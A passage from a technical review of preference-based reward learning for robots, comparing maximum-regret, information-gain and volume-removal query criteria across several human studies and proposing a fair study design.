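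One alternative also used information gain, but with random trajectories in random scenes. The other planned for the robot's mean estimate of the weights and added some random exploration. The table shows the medians. The correlations are between the learned rewards and the rewards the researchers specified.

| Method | Correlation, table | Correlation, delivery | Ease (1 to 7) | Mental workload |
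|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random trajectories, random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Mean estimate with exploration | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

CRED was significantly better on every measure, except that its advantage over random trajectories in the table task's correlation was not significant. In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories in random scenes had done better than CRED, but people found them hard to interpret. The simulations also ran for more than six questions, which may explain part of the reversal.

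This is encouraging for maximum regret, which also shows people the best trajectories for plausible weights. The support is indirect because CRED also changed the scenes, and it chose the pairs by information gain rather than regret. People may find the pair with the largest regret harder to choose between than another pair from the same set, for example if they want a compromise between the two trajectories.

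Merker and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people what to look at. Their 12 participants worked on the coffee task with an ordinary and an informed prior, each with and without explanations. Each of these four conditions had two tasks of ten questions, so everyone answered 80 questions. The robot's earlier demonstrations had neglected the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the person in the other. The explanations drew attention to the neglected feature.

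To measure success, the researchers took the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest and averaged their true rewards, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. The informed prior and the explanations each raised this reward significantly, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations made the questions easier and their purpose clearer, and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked to balance the features without guidance.

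Explanations had looked less useful in the simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated users already considered every feature, so directing their attention could only remove information from their answers. Real people seem to have needed explanations to direct their attention. The options in a maximum-regret question can differ in several features at once, and simulations that assume perfect attention would not show whether this is a problem for real people.

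Participants in this study saw only simulated trajectories, because running arbitrary ones on a real robot is unsafe. Maximum-regret queries would carry the same risk. Early in the questioning, some plausible weight vectors may give little weight to a person's safety, and the trajectories that score best under them could pass very close to someone.

### Measuring regret when the weights are unknown

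Computing regret requires the person's true weights, which a real person can't report. Estimating them from additional answers is risky, because an error in the estimate can reverse the result. For example, the delivery robot from the earlier sections chooses between a fast route F, a middle route M and a safe route S. A person with weights of (0.55, 0.45) on speed and clearance loses nothing with M and 0.205 with F. If the researchers estimated those weights as (0.9, 0.1), they would measure a regret of 0.11 for M and zero for F.

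Testing how well a method predicts participants' further answers does not require knowing their true weights, but it does not measure regret. In the 2021 simulations by Wilde and colleagues, maximum regret predicted answers poorly even though it found good trajectories. A human study that used only this test could rank maximum regret last even if participants were satisfied with the robot's behaviour.

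A direct comparison of the final trajectories works better. Suppose one criterion leads the robot to trajectory A and another leads it to trajectory B. If $\phi^*$ describes the best trajectory for the person's true weights $w$, the difference in regret is

$$(w\cdot\phi^*-w\cdot\phi_A)-(w\cdot\phi^*-w\cdot\phi_B)=w\cdot\phi_B-w\cdot\phi_A.$$

If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then A has the lower regret, apart from errors in the person's judgement. Both regrets are measured against the same best trajectory, so this comparison does not require knowing the reward weights. The final comparison in the 2019 study by Bıyık and colleagues can therefore be read as showing that information gain left people with less regret than volume removal. It does not show how much less, or how far either trajectory was from the best.

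The researchers could estimate the size of the difference in seconds. If the person prefers A, the researchers could add a delay to A and increase it until the person no longer prefers it. The length of that delay would be the estimate of the regret difference. This assumes that the person minds each added second about equally.

### Assigning a reward to participants

Researchers can also tell participants what to want, which provides a reference for computing regret. *CRED* did this by asking people to avoid passing over electronics on the table. But the specified reward was more precise than the instruction. It gave a weight of −2 to each point of the path above electronics and −1 to each unit of path length, so a detour was worthwhile only if it added less than two units of length for each point avoided. Someone who followed the instruction strictly would accept a longer detour and appear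 to be wrong.

Merker and colleagues named the four objectives of the coffee task for participants and showed them three trajectories chosen under the true reward. People can learn something about the balance between objectives from such examples, but they still have to infer it.

Mirenzi and Admoni used a picture of the correct arrangement of a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Their participants did not answer the robot's questions. They taught it by building pairs of arrangements, one better than the other. The reward was linear in three features for each object: its two coordinates relative to the plate and the negative of its squared distance from the plate. For positive $c$, the reward for one object can be rewritten as

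$$a\,\Delta x+b\,\Delta z-c\,(\Delta x^2+\Delta z^2)=\text{constant}-c\left[\left(\Delta x-\frac{a}{2c}\right)^2+\left(\Delta z-\frac{b}{2c}\right)^2\right].$$

The best position is therefore $(a/2c,\;b/2c)$, and the regret for a misplaced object is $c$ times its squared distance from there. The picture shows the best positions but not the value of $c$ for each object, so participants could not tell from it whether a misplaced cup was worse than a misplaced fork.

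Participants took turns with a simulated second teacher, whose lessons they could not see. In two of the three conditions analysed, the robot first showed the participant a pair of arrangements to convey what it already knew. This pair either summarised the robot's average belief or corrected for what the participant was likely to have missed.

Mirenzi and Admoni measured regret as an average over the robot's remaining hypotheses, as if the robot drew one at random and planned for it. They added up each participant's reductions in regret during that person's own rounds. This measure also counts uncertainty that might not affect a robot that plans for its mean weights. In the delivery example, before any questions, it gives a person with the weights (0.55, 0.45) a regret of 0.13, although that robot would take M and the person would lose nothing.

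The corrective pairs led to higher final alignment than either no information (p = 0.006) or the summaries (p = 0.018). They also reduced regret more than no information did (p = 0.038), but not significantly more than the summaries did (p = 0.476). With real people too, then, whether the corrective pairs significantly outperformed the summaries depended on the measure. This may be partly because final alignment also reflected the second teacher's lessons.

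The experiment included two more conditions in which the robot chose the questions by volume removal, but the paper does not analyse them. Researchers could use the same set-up, with maximum-regret and information-gain conditions added, to compare all three criteria by the regret that remains after the questions.

### How to test maximum regret fairly

A fair study would give every participant questions chosen by maximum regret, information gain and volume removal, in random order and without saying which criterion chose each question. The three criteria should share a response model and a set of candidate trajectories, each of which is best for some plausible reward weights. Otherwise a difference in results could come from the candidates rather than the criteria, as may have happened in the *CRED* study. *APReL* implements all three criteria, so the same program could run every condition.

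One part of the study would use assigned rewards. Participants could learn a scoring rule, practise with feedback until they reliably recognised the higher-scoring trajectory, and receive a bonus that depended on the robot's final score. The videos should not display the feature values, because participants could then calculate the answers instead of judging the motion. Some of the assigned rewards should favour a compromise, because a maximum-regret question can leave people with such rewards indifferent. In this part, the researchers could compute the regret of the robot's planned trajectory after every answer and check whether one criterion performs best after five questions and another after ten, as happened in some simulations.

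In the other part, participants would answer according to their own preferences and then compare the final trajectories directly, with an "about equal" option. This part is necessary because people with an assigned scoring rule may hesitate less than people still working out what they want. In both parts, the study should record how easy participants found each question and how long they took to answer it. If the study also tests predictions, the validation questions should include pairs of good trajectories as well as random pairs, because random pairs put maximum regret at a disadvantage.

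A study using the simulated car would show whether the criteria perform similarly when most features affect every trajectory. A study using a robot that crosses a map with many marked areas would test maximum regret where its advantage in simulation was largest. In both tasks, the researchers should also measure regret in new scenarios.

Such a study would need more participants than most earlier ones. In the 2021 simulation, maximum regret outperformed information gain by about 0.4 standard deviations after five slider answers. If the difference among people were equally large, a study in which everyone tried both criteria would need about 50 to 100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, depending on how closely each person's results under the two criteria are correlated. With 18 participants, the size of the first slider study, the average difference would have to be about 0.7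 times the standard deviation of the individual differences for the same chance of detection. The significant effects that Mirenzi and Admoni found with 101 participants were between 0.24 and 0.30 on that scale.
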